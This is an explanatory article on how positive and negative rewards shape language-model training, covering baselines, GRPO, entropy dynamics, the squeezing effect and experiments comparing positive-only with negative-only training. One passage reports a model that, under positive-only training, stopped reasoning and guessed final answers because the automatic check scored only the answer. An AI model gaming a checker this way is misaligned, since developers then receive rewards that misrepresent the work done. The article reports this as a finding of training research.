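# Praise and Criticism as Training Signals for Language Models

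## What counts as praise and criticism in training?

In language model training, praise and criticism are the signals that mark a model's answers as good or bad. Praise includes a user's thumbs-up, a positive reward from an automatic check, and being the preferred answer in a comparison of two. Criticism includes a thumbs-down, a negative reward, and being the rejected answer in a comparison. Training makes praised answers more probable and criticized ones less probable. Mathematically, the two operations are the same formula with the sign reversed. It is less clear whether the model learns the same things from both, and this matters because developers can choose how much of each signal to use.

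### How developers train a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total, so a token's probability depends only on how its logit compares with the others. A sampling program draws one token, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with trial and error, a model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt is called a policy. The entropy of a policy measures how widely it spreads its probability. It is zero for a policy that always produces the same answer and one bit for a policy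 that splits its probability evenly between two answers.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make each next token in a huge body of text more probable. The resulting model does little except continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name and then scraps of web text about online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had gone through the later stages of training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

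In the next stage, supervised finetuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. Every example is one to imitate, so this stage uses only praise.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) introduces criticism. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score r. Under the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 88 percent. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding 100 to every score wouldn't change the predictions. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and a score of 3 means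 nothing without another score to compare it with.

The language model then generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. According to Lambert, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for this last stage when training InstructGPT, whose methods ChatGPT inherited.

A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and maximising its scores without restraint can cost the model other things, grammatical text among them, as Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, point out. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it. Training maximises

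E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y an answer, π the policy and π_ref the reference model, and E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own answers. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over those same answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started.

In mathematics and programming, developers don't need a reward model. A program checks the final answer or runs the code, and the result is a verifiable reward. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026), in *One Offset, Two Directions*, call training with such rewards the dominant way to improve language models' reasoning. Lambert notes that many of these training runs drop the KL penalty.

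### What each form of feedback reveals

Feedback comes in several forms, and they differ in how much a developer can learn from them about an answer taken by itself.

| Form | What the rater or program supplies | What it reveals about absolute quality |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A verdict on one answer | Good or bad by the rater's own threshold, with no degree |
| Score, such as 1 to 5 | A place on a scale for one answer | A degree of quality, if raters use the scale alike |
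| Pair | Which of two answers is better | Nothing: both may be good, or both bad |
| Automatic check | Pass or fail on a fixed test | A firm verdict on what the test covers, and on nothing else |
| Written comment | Reasons, corrections, sometimes a verdict | As much as the writer put in, though turning it into a training signal takes extra work |

Training on human preferences usually uses pairs of answers. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often incorrect and only better than the alternative, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. Raters commonly mark how strongly they prefer one answer, on a five-point scale that allows a tie or an eight-point scale that does not. Developers then usually record only which answer was preferred, so slight and overwhelming preferences get the same label.

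Converting feedback from one form to another can turn praise into criticism, or criticism into praise. One simple way to make pairs from scores is to match the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. An answer that scored 4 out of 5 then counts as criticism if its partner scored 5, and an answer that scored 2 counts as praise if the rest scored 1. Converting pairs into single labels can cause a similar problem. Ethayarajh and colleagues developed a training method that needs only single answers labeled desirable or undesirable, which they describe as cheaper and more abundant than preferences. They obtained such labels by splitting n pairs into 2n separate examples, a process that labels the better of two bad answers as desirable.

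Preference pairs don't need a human rater when the task has a structure that can be checked. Lambert's example is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A developer prompts a model once with the rule and once without it, then labels the poem that follows the rule as chosen and the other as rejected, regardless of which is the better poem.

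### Why the sign of a reward is relative

Numerical rewards look more absolute than pairs, since a reward of 3 seems to be praise whatever else happens. The training formula does not treat it so. In the basic algorithm, REINFORCE, an answer y with reward r changes the parameters in proportion to

(r − b) · ∇ log π(y)

The second factor is the direction of parameter change that makes y more probable. Here b is the baseline, and r − b is the advantage. Training makes the answer more probable when the advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative, so whether a reward counts as praise depends on the baseline.

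Take a prompt with two possible answers, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 3. A baseline of 0 gives advantages of +1 and +3, and the update reinforces whichever answer comes up. With a baseline of 2 the advantages are −1 and +1: criticism for the poorer answer, praise for the better. With a baseline of 4 they are −3 and −1, and the update suppresses both. Yet the average update is identical in all three cases, and the proof takes two lines:

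E[(r(y) − b) · ∇ log π(y)] = E[r(y) · ∇ log π(y)] − b · Σ π(y) · ∇ log π(y)

Σ π(y) · ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities of all answers sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the term with b vanishes. Reinforcing both answers therefore raises the probability of the one reinforced more strongly and lowers the probability of the other.

Training draws a few answers, takes a step, and draws the next answers from the updated policy, without ever computing that average. Suppose both answers start at a probability of 50 percent and the model has a single parameter, the logit of the better answer minus the logit of the worse one. At a learning rate of 1, one draw changes this parameter as follows.

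| Baseline | Step if the reward-1 answer comes up | Step if the reward-3 answer comes up | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

With a baseline of 0, drawing the poorer answer once raises its probability from 50 to 62 percent. It is then more likely to be drawn again, and a second draw raises it to 71 percent. With a baseline of 4, the unlucky draw is the better answer, whose probability falls to 38 percent. The poorer answer is then more likely to be drawn next, and drawing it lowers its probability and raises the better answer's to 65 percent. The noise is the same at both baselines, since every first step differs from the average by exactly 1.

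Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, named these two patterns. A low baseline produces "committal" behaviour, in which the policy repeats its recent actions regardless of their quality, and a high baseline produces "non-committal" behaviour, in which the policy keeps its entropy for longer. To rule out noise as the cause, they compared baselines at equal distances above and below the one with the least variance. In their first test, the policy chose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting with a probability below 1 percent of choosing the best one. All 15 runs with the higher baseline found the best action, some of them slowly, while some runs with the lower baseline settled permanently on the action worth 0.7. In a simpler problem with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5 and 22 percent of 100 runs ended on the action worth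 0, with more doing so at larger step sizes.

They also proved that the least noisy baseline can keep a policy from learning the best action. In the three-action problem, that baseline can fall below the second-best reward. Drawing the second-best action then reinforces it, and the policy has a positive probability of getting stuck on it permanently. Any baseline between the best and second-best rewards prevents this, despite the extra noise. In the example with rewards 1 and 3, that means any baseline between 1 and 3.

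These problems are tiny, and the proofs concern the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each step by the probability of the action drawn, so rare actions can cause very large updates. For the ordinary gradient, Chung and colleagues proved that the two-action problem does eventually reach the better action, though in practice runs could stay stuck for a long time. The modest conclusion that carries over is that equal averages do not imply equal learning. Other work suggests the same. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) follows up the suggestion that curbing committal behaviour may matter more than reducing variance, and measures commitment by how fast all other actions lose probability if the same action is drawn every time. *ABC* (2026) contains an example in which using the average reward as the baseline, the textbook choice, makes the updates noisier.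 With rewards of 0 and 1, this happens once the policy picks the better action more than two thirds of the time, and at 90 percent the variance is 64 times the variance with no baseline.

The average is nonetheless the standard baseline for language models. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, draws a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation. If 2 of 8 answers to a mathematics problem are correct, with a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the mean is 0.25. Before the division, each correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If 6 of the 8 are correct, the advantages are +0.25 and −0.75, so a mistake on an easy problem receives heavier criticism than one on a hard problem. If all 8 are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

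Even the choice of comparison group is unsettled. Zhou and colleagues grouped answers by solution strategy and moved the baseline towards or away from the mean of the answers that shared a strategy. With the same sampling, both shifts modestly raised the share of competition problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts, compared with an unshifted baseline. However, plain GRPO without the strategies did about as well on most of the tests.

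The two-line proof assumes that the answers come from the current policy, which is often untrue in real training. Developers reuse older answers to save computation, and then the baseline changes the average update too. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, showed that a negative baseline pulls the policy towards the model that produced the answers, while a positive one pushes it away. Meta's AsymRE method uses this effect. According to *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), it sets the baseline below the group mean to favour learning from good answers. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that lowering the baseline in this way is equivalent to adding some supervised finetuning on the old answers, both good and bad.

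### Three places where an asymmetry can arise

After training, a model may favor what it learned from praise or what it learned from criticism. The cause can be the raters, the weights in the objective, or the update to the model, and each has a different remedy.

Raters may approve more readily than they disapprove, or weigh a fault more heavily than an equal merit. Either tendency skews the data before training starts.

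The developer chooses how much weight to give praise and criticism. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, multiply the term for accepted answers by α and the term for rejected answers by 1 − α, so α = 1 trains on praise alone and α = 0 on criticism alone. The method of Ethayarajh and colleagues also has separate weights for desirable and undesirable answers, while Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs without a separate reward model, combines the two signals by acting on the gap between them. GRPO gives praise and criticism equal total weight. In the example with 2 correct answers out of 8, the advantages sum to +1.5 for the correct answers and −1.5 for the incorrect ones.

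In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke that balance by holding the weight on correct programs fixed and varying the weight on failed ones. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 25,000 programming problems. Entropy collapsed faster when failures had less weight, which agrees with what Chung and colleagues saw with low baselines. Extra weight on failures preserved entropy and brought quick early gains, but these later faded.

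Equal weights still do not guarantee equal effects, because the logarithm of a probability has a maximum of zero, reached when the answer is certain, but no minimum. A term that rewards the model for making an answer less probable can therefore grow without limit. Le Roux and colleagues found that this made plain REINFORCE on old answers collapse into mostly unusable output after an initial improvement. Abdolmaleki and colleagues saw the same asymmetry in their method, which needed a KL term to learn from rejected answers alone but did not need one to learn from accepted answers.

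Changing the weights on praise and criticism can partly offset an imbalance in how many answers receive each. Le Roux and colleagues built two sets of 50,000 answers to grade-school mathematics problems, one with 10 percent correct answers and one with 50 percent, and gave correct answers a reward of +1 and incorrect ones −1. If a share p of the answers is correct, subtracting a baseline c from the rewards changes the effective share to p(1 − c) / (1 + (1 − 2p)c), so a baseline of 0.8 makes the half-correct set count as 10 percent correct. Under their own training method, which limits the runaway effect of criticism, accuracy peaked at an effective share of 10 to 20 percent for both sets. Reweighting made up for most of the fivefold difference in the data, though selecting answers to reach the same share gave slightly but consistently better results.

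## What does one rewarded or penalised answer change in the model?

Training multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability, ∇ log π(y), by the advantage, so flipping the advantage's sign reverses the update. For one very small step, criticism therefore does exactly the opposite of praise. They differ in which tokens the updates affect and in what happens over many steps.

### One step through the softmax

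Consider a single position in an answer, where the model has a logit z_v for each possible next token v. If training has drawn token y there, then

log π(y) = z_y − log Σ exp(z_u)

The first term depends only on the drawn token's own logit. The derivative of the second with respect to z_v is exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u), which is simply π(v), the probability of v. Hence

∂ log π(y) / ∂z_v = 1[v = y] − π(v)

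where 1[v = y] equals 1 for the drawn token and 0 for every other. As Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, set out, a step of size η with advantage a adds ηa(1 − π(y)) to the drawn token's logit and subtracts ηaπ(v) from each of the others. Praise raises the drawn token's logit and lowers all the rest. Criticism lowers it and raises the rest in proportion to their present probabilities.

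An answer may have hundreds of tokens, and under GRPO they all share one advantage. GRPO therefore penalises the grammar and correct steps in a wrong algebra solution along with the mistake. The factor 1 − π(y) limits the damage, because a token with a probability of 0.99 moves by only 0.01 of a full step, while one with a probability of 0.05 moves by 0.95. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason why criticism can correct mistakes without erasing what the model learned in pretraining.

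### An example with four tokens

Suppose there are four possible next tokens with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the step size is 1. Real steps are far smaller, but the directions are the same.

| Update | A | B | C | D | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.65 |
| Reward A | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.36 |
| Reward C | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 1.77 |
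| Penalise A | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 1.73 |
| Penalise C | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.35 |
| Penalise D | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 1.43 |

Penalising C lowers its logit by 0.85 and raises the logits of A, B and D by 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05. D's probability still falls, even though its logit rises, because A's logit rises much more.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derived a formula for the change in every token's probability. It implies that when a small step penalises y, another token v gains probability only if π(v) + π(y) is greater than Σπ², the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. In the example, that sum is 0.365. If the step penalises A, every other token meets this condition, since even D has 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55. If it penalises C, B meets the condition, at 0.45, but D doesn't, at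 0.20. If it penalises D, only A meets it.

### When criticism makes a model more varied

In the table, penalising the favourite raises entropy and penalising a rarer token lowers it. For praise the pattern is reversed. Wang and colleagues proved the general rule. Give each token a score S(v) = π(v)(H + log π(v)), where H is the entropy in natural units (one bit is about 0.69 of them). For small steps, the entropy changes by

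ΔH ≈ −ηa(S(y) − S̄)

where S̄ is the average score, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Praise lowers entropy when the drawn token scores above average, and criticism of the same token raises it. If only the drawn token's logit moved, the dividing line would lie at a probability of exp(−H), or 0.32 in the example. The shifts in the other logits push it up to about 0.40, and only A is above that. Criticism therefore diversifies a model only when it hits a choice the model was confident in.

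Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested this kind of effect during training. They picked out the most probable and least probable 20 percent of tokens, separately for correct and incorrect answers, and multiplied their advantages by 5 or by 0.2. All four results match the example. Extra praise for probable tokens sped up the fall in entropy, and extra criticism of improbable tokens also lowered it. Entropy rose with extra praise for improbable tokens or extra criticism of probable ones.

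The results match the formula less closely in a second test, where Tang and colleagues sorted tokens by how uncertain the model was at that position. Where uncertainty was low, extra praise changed almost nothing, as the factor 1 − π(y) predicts, but extra criticism made entropy fall faster. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the model quickly suppressing confident mistakes and so becoming more certain. By the formula, however, penalising a confident choice should raise entropy at that position. The faster fall may instead come from the occasional improbable token sampled there, which gets a nearly full-size update because 1 − π(y) is close to 1.

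A3PO, a training method based on the finding, gives extra weight to improbable tokens in correct answers and probable tokens in incorrect ones, then gradually removes the extra weight. Qwen2.5-7B-Math averaged 40.4 percent on five reasoning benchmarks when trained with A3PO, compared with 36.3 percent when trained with DAPO, the GRPO variant that A3PO builds on. Keeping the extra weight for too long could make performance collapse.

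Zhang and colleagues trained one model using only the token updates that their formula marked as raising entropy, and another using only those marked as lowering it. The first model kept its variety but earned poor rewards, so more entropy is not always better. The second improved early, then became less varied and explored less. The entropy-raising updates clustered on connecting words such as "and", "that" and "first", where many continuations are possible, while the entropy-lowering updates clustered on words such as "find", "product" and "final".

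### Why entropy usually falls

Token frequency can't fully explain falling entropy, though it is a common explanation. *STARE* (2026) and Zhang and colleagues both point out that a model mostly draws its likely tokens, so most praise goes to tokens where it lowers entropy. But Wang and colleagues proved that the effects average to zero if every drawn token gets the same advantage. In the example, praising A lowers entropy by about 0.14 natural units per unit of step size, while praising B, C or D raises it by the same amount on average. Half of all draws produce A, so the effects cancel.

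How entropy changes depends on whether the likely tokens also earn the higher rewards. If A is the only correct token, entropy falls on average. If only C is correct instead, entropy rises until C becomes the most likely token.

This holds equally for training on praise alone and on criticism alone. When A is correct, rewarding only A lowers entropy by 0.07 per draw on average, and so does penalising only B, C and D. Zhu and colleagues' definitions imply this equivalence, since they define praise-only training as maximising the total probability of correct answers and criticism-only training as minimising the total probability of incorrect ones. The two totals sum to 1, so the objectives are the same and so are their exact gradients.

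Any difference between the two in a real run must come from what the exact calculation leaves out, such as the limited sample of answers, caps on update size, repeated steps on one batch, and the optimiser's rescaling of each step. Chung and colleagues showed on small problems that sampling alone can lead runs with equal average updates to different outcomes.

The evidence on how well such formulas describe real training is mixed. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) used a related approximation, based on the covariance between tokens' log-probabilities and their advantages. It correctly predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 intervals between saved versions of a model, with a median error of 12.7 percent in the size of the change. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between consecutive training steps.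 It suggests this is because the theory assumes plain gradient descent, whereas practical training uses other optimisers. Single steps also fluctuate a lot, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### Why praise stops and criticism does not

Praising a token raises its logit by a step proportional to 1 − π(y), where π(y) is the token's probability, so the steps shrink to zero as the token approaches certainty. Criticism lowers the logit by a step that grows as the token becomes less likely, from half the maximum size at a probability of 0.5 to 0.999 of it at 0.001. The token's logit therefore keeps falling at nearly full speed long after its probability is close to zero, and the logits of the other tokens keep rising.

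After five steps of penalising C in the example, its probability falls to 0.00007. The probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.94, while that of B falls from 0.30 to 0.05, even though no update penalised B.

This runaway caused the collapse that Le Roux and colleagues saw when training on old answers. Early stopping, a baseline or a KL penalty can contain it, but the researchers argue that all three work by partly or wholly ignoring the bad answers, which limits what the model can learn from them.

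### The squeezing effect

B's decline is an example of what Ren (2025) calls the squeezing effect in the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. The thesis, which draws on joint work with Danica Sutherland, examines what happens when training penalises one output of a softmax. The penalised output always loses probability, and the most probable of the remaining outputs always gains. Among the other outputs, probable ones tend to gain and improbable ones tend to lose. The effect tends to be stronger when the model is already concentrated on a few outputs or when the penalised output was unlikely to begin with.

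The test with Σπ² explains most of this for small steps. The sum is an average of the probabilities, each weighted by itself, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The most likely token therefore always passes when another token is penalised. Fewer of the other tokens pass when the distribution is more concentrated, because Σπ² is larger, or when the penalised token is rarer, because it contributes less towards reaching that sum. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.90, the sum is at least 0.81. The remaining tokens' probabilities total only 0.10, so no two of them can reach it, and penalising any of them raises only the most likely token's probability.

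Ren also offers an intuition. A token's probability is a fraction, and training can shrink it by reducing the numerator or enlarging the denominator. Because the denominator is a sum of exponentials, raising the largest logit enlarges it most. When the most likely token is close to certain, adding 1 to its logit lowers a rare token's log-probability almost as much as subtracting 1 from the rare token's own logit. The gradient both raises the most likely token's logit and lowers the rare token's.

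If a model's most likely answer is wrong, penalising a different wrong answer that it would hardly ever have given mainly makes the first wrong answer even more likely.

Ren's guarantees concern a single output in a simplified model where only the last layer learns, so they don't cover everything that can happen in a long answer. The effect also appears outside that setting, in models that handle both images and text. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces it to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already assigns low probability. Direct Preference Optimization makes smaller updates on a pair as the gap between the two answers widens, but the reduction is often too small, and the rejected answer's contribution to the update remains disproportionately large and noisy.

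### The model's own mistakes and other people's

The source of a penalised answer therefore matters. In on-policy training, the answers come from the current model, so a rare token is seldom penalised. In the example, the model would sample C 15 percent of the time at first, 5 percent after one penalty and about 1 percent after two. The average push on a token is its probability multiplied by 1 − π(y), which shrinks towards zero as the token becomes less likely. Off-policy training, which uses answers from an older model or another writer, has no such limit. A rejected answer in a fixed dataset is penalised on every pass, however improbable it has become. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* concludes that failures drawn from another policy are not particularly worth learning from.

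Zhu and colleagues' analysis understates the effect of criticism because it differentiates π(y) instead of log π(y), which multiplies every logit change by π(y). Penalising C would then lower its logit by 0.13 instead of 0.85, and penalising A would lower A's by 0.25 instead of 0.50. The directions don't change, but rare tokens barely move and squeezing seems negligible. In on-policy training, however, π(y) already determines how often a token is sampled, so multiplying a sampled token's update by π(y) counts its rarity twice.

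The loss that Zhu and colleagues used in their experiments doesn't have this problem. It divides π(y) by the probability the token had when the model generated the answer. This cancels the extra factor on the first update of each batch, and nearly cancels it on later updates if the model has changed little. Sampling a rare token therefore leads to an almost full-sized update. On-policy sampling makes penalties on rare tokens infrequent, but each one is as strong as it would be off-policy.

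Their other main point, that criticism redistributes probability according to the model's existing preferences, still holds after the correction. They contrast criticism with an entropy bonus, a term that developers add to the objective to keep outputs varied. The bonus makes likely tokens less likely and can lift implausible ones. In the example, it raises D's logit five times as much as B's, while penalising A raises B's six times as much as D's. Favouring the model's second choices helps only if they are sensible, and criticism has to stop before it has penalised them all too. One of the models that Tang and colleagues trained on criticism alone drifted into garbled text.

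### Effects on other answers

A model's logits all depend on shared parameters, so an update on one answer also changes the probability of similar answers and of answers to other prompts. The softmax calculation leaves this out because it treats the logits at each position as if they could move independently.

Ren measured this for praise by finetuning models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on preferred answers from two public datasets, with 5,000 training examples from each. At intervals, Ren checked the probability of other possible answers to 500 of the prompts. Rephrasings of the praised answer, which the model never trained on, became more likely at first and less likely later. Their similarity to the praised answer initially raised their probability. As the model grew confident in that answer, this effect weakened and competition for probability made the rephrasings less likely.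 Scrambled versions of the praised answer, with the same words in random order, were too different from it for this effect to raise their probability, which declined throughout.

By contrast, the model grew steadily more likely to answer a prompt with the preferred answer to a different training question, because it was also learning that answer for its own question. Ren hypothesises that this contributes to one type of hallucination, in which a model reuses a phrase or fact that was right in another context. The effects of criticism spread through the same shared parameters, so penalising one answer can also make similar good answers less likely.

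## What happens when a reasoning model learns only from successes or only from failures?

Rewarding only a model's correct answers (positive-only training) and penalising only its incorrect ones (negative-only training) had different effects in real training runs, although on average they should have the same effect. Positive-only training usually made answers shorter and less varied. Negative-only training usually preserved variety, and for some models it raised accuracy about as much as ordinary training, but other models got worse under both methods.

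### Measuring accuracy and variety with pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large k also depends on how varied the answers are. Suppose a test has two problems. One model always solves the first problem and never the second, while another solves each problem half of the time. Both models have a pass@1 of 50 percent. With eight attempts per problem, the first model still scores 50 percent, while the second model scores over 99 percent.

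Drawing exactly k answers per problem gives a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. With 2 correct answers out of 8, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79 percent.

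A high pass@k is useful when a program can pick out the correct attempt, as unit tests can for code. It also matters for further training, because reinforcement learning can't reinforce a correct answer that the model never produces. At large k, however, lucky guesses also raise the score. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23 percent of the time.

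### A model that improved without any praise

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised for mathematics, on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset. In each round the model wrote 8 answers to each of 1,024 problems, and a program checked the final answers. One copy of the model learned only from the correct answers and another only from the incorrect ones. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model on all the answers, with GRPO and with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that trains a second network to predict the baseline.

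| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
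| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Negative-only training, which never reinforces correct answers, raised pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points and did not lower the pass rate at 256 attempts. Positive-only training raised pass@1 by 10.9 points, but the model did worse than before training when given four or more attempts.

The AIME 2025 and AMC23 results deserve less weight because the tests are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7 and 53.3 percent is two problems, and AMC23 has 40. The 5.7-point gap on MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, is hard to attribute to chance. Positive-only training also had the best pass@1 on both small tests, so its weakness is in the variety of its answers more than the accuracy of its first attempts.

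The contrast was starker with Qwen3-4B, which has a "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length before answering, and a non-thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues trained the non-thinking mode. Without further training, the thinking mode scores 94.5 percent on MATH in one attempt. Negative-only training brought the non-thinking mode to 94.0 percent and GRPO brought it to 93.9, while positive-only training did not improve it and lowered its pass@k on MATH and AMC23. The model evidently had the ability already, and rewarding its dominant way of answering only made that way more dominant.

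### Why variety fell with praise and survived criticism

Zhu and colleagues tracked Qwen2.5-Math-7B's entropy on test problems. It dropped fast under positive-only training and stayed near its starting level under negative-only training, with PPO and GRPO in between. They attribute this to praise concentrating probability on the answers the model happened to sample, while criticism moves it to alternatives that were already plausible.

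If a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, positive-only training is REINFORCE with a baseline of 0, and negative-only training is REINFORCE with a baseline of 1. The entropy curves therefore agree with Chung and colleagues' results on tiny problems, where policies committed early under low baselines and stayed varied under high ones.

The two procedures also update on different problems. When all 8 answers to a problem are correct, positive-only training reinforces all 8, although accuracy cannot improve further. These updates would cancel if averaged over every possible answer, but with only 8 samples they push the model randomly towards whichever solutions came up. Negative-only training makes no update. When all 8 answers are wrong, positive-only training makes no update, and negative-only training penalises all 8 with no information about what would work. Positive-only training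 is therefore likely to do most of its damage on problems that are easy for the model, and negative-only training on problems that are too hard.

Weighted-REINFORCE, Zhu and colleagues' variant, keeps both signals but multiplies praise by 0.1. Apart from the overall step size, this is the same as subtracting a baseline of 0.91 from the reward. On MATH, it matched PPO's pass@1 and had the best or joint best score for up to 64 attempts. The small amount of praise also made training more stable. When runs continued for hundreds of updates, accuracy declined noticeably under negative-only training but not under Weighted-REINFORCE.

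### Models that one-sided training harmed

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three models and a different set of problems, DAPO-Math. Entropy followed the same pattern, and answers grew shorter under positive-only training and longer under negative-only training.

Positive-only and negative-only training each improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model Zhu and colleagues had used, but less than DAPO, which uses both signals. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, got worse under both, and the damage grew as training continued. Negative-only training did less harm than positive-only training on problems outside the training set, even though the model's reward during training was lower.

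Qwen3-8B-Base, a general pretrained model, failed in two ways. Under positive-only training, its reward fell sharply and then recovered, but only because the model had stopped reasoning and was guessing the final answer. The automatic check covered only that answer, so a lucky guess earned as much praise as a full solution. (*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) drops praise altogether for tasks where a check can prove an answer wrong but not right.) Under negative-only training, the reward fluctuated without steady progress, and some answers turned into garbled text. Tang and colleagues attribute this to repeated penalties, which kept moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones came up.

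Tang and colleagues also counted short word sequences in the answers. Positive-only training produced the most sequences that had already appeared in correct answers, while negative-only training produced the most that had never appeared before. They call the new sequences "discovery", but that term overstates what the measure shows, since garbled text would also score well on it.

Next they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on both signals, multiplying the advantages of either the correct or the incorrect answers by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. The results depended mainly on the ratio between the two weights. Giving praise half as much weight as criticism produced the best accuracy on new problems. More praise sped up early progress but narrowed the answers, and more criticism slowed learning. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model also compute slightly different probabilities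 for the same token. Criticism widened this gap, and large gaps can make training collapse.

This is why A3PO, Tang and colleagues' training method, applies its extra token weights only temporarily. The multiplier starts at 2 and falls by 0.005 per step, so the extra weight is gone after 200 of the 300 steps. A3PO beat DAPO by 3.3 to 4.6 points on average across the three models, while Weighted-REINFORCE beat DAPO by about one point. On Qwen3-8B-Base, A3PO averaged 53.2 percent on three mathematics tests. Removing either the extra praise or the extra criticism lowered that average to 50.8. Tang and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its score on the same benchmarks they report, which probably inflates all the scores somewhat.

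### Why the two sets of results differ

The two groups disagree less than it seems. On the one model they both tested, both found that negative-only training raises accuracy and still performs well when the model gets many attempts. In Tang and colleagues' runs, it matched DAPO at pass@32. Negative-only training failed on models that Zhu and colleagues did not test.

The results depend on the starting model. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic puzzles, using pass@k before training to measure how good each model already was at each task. Negative-only training helped mainly where the model was already strong. Where the model was weaker, it stabilized entropy without reliably improving accuracy, although ordinary training raised Qwen's score from 1.5 to 42.6 percent on one set of puzzles. This fits Zhu and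 colleagues' explanation, since criticism can shift probability to good alternatives only if the model already has some.

Strength can't explain everything, however. The distilled model was the strongest of Tang and colleagues' three after ordinary training, and one-sided training still harmed it. Other differences between the experiments may have contributed:

- Tang and colleagues describe MATH as a simple training set. If DAPO-Math contained more problems that their models never solved, negative-only training would have spent more updates on hopeless cases.
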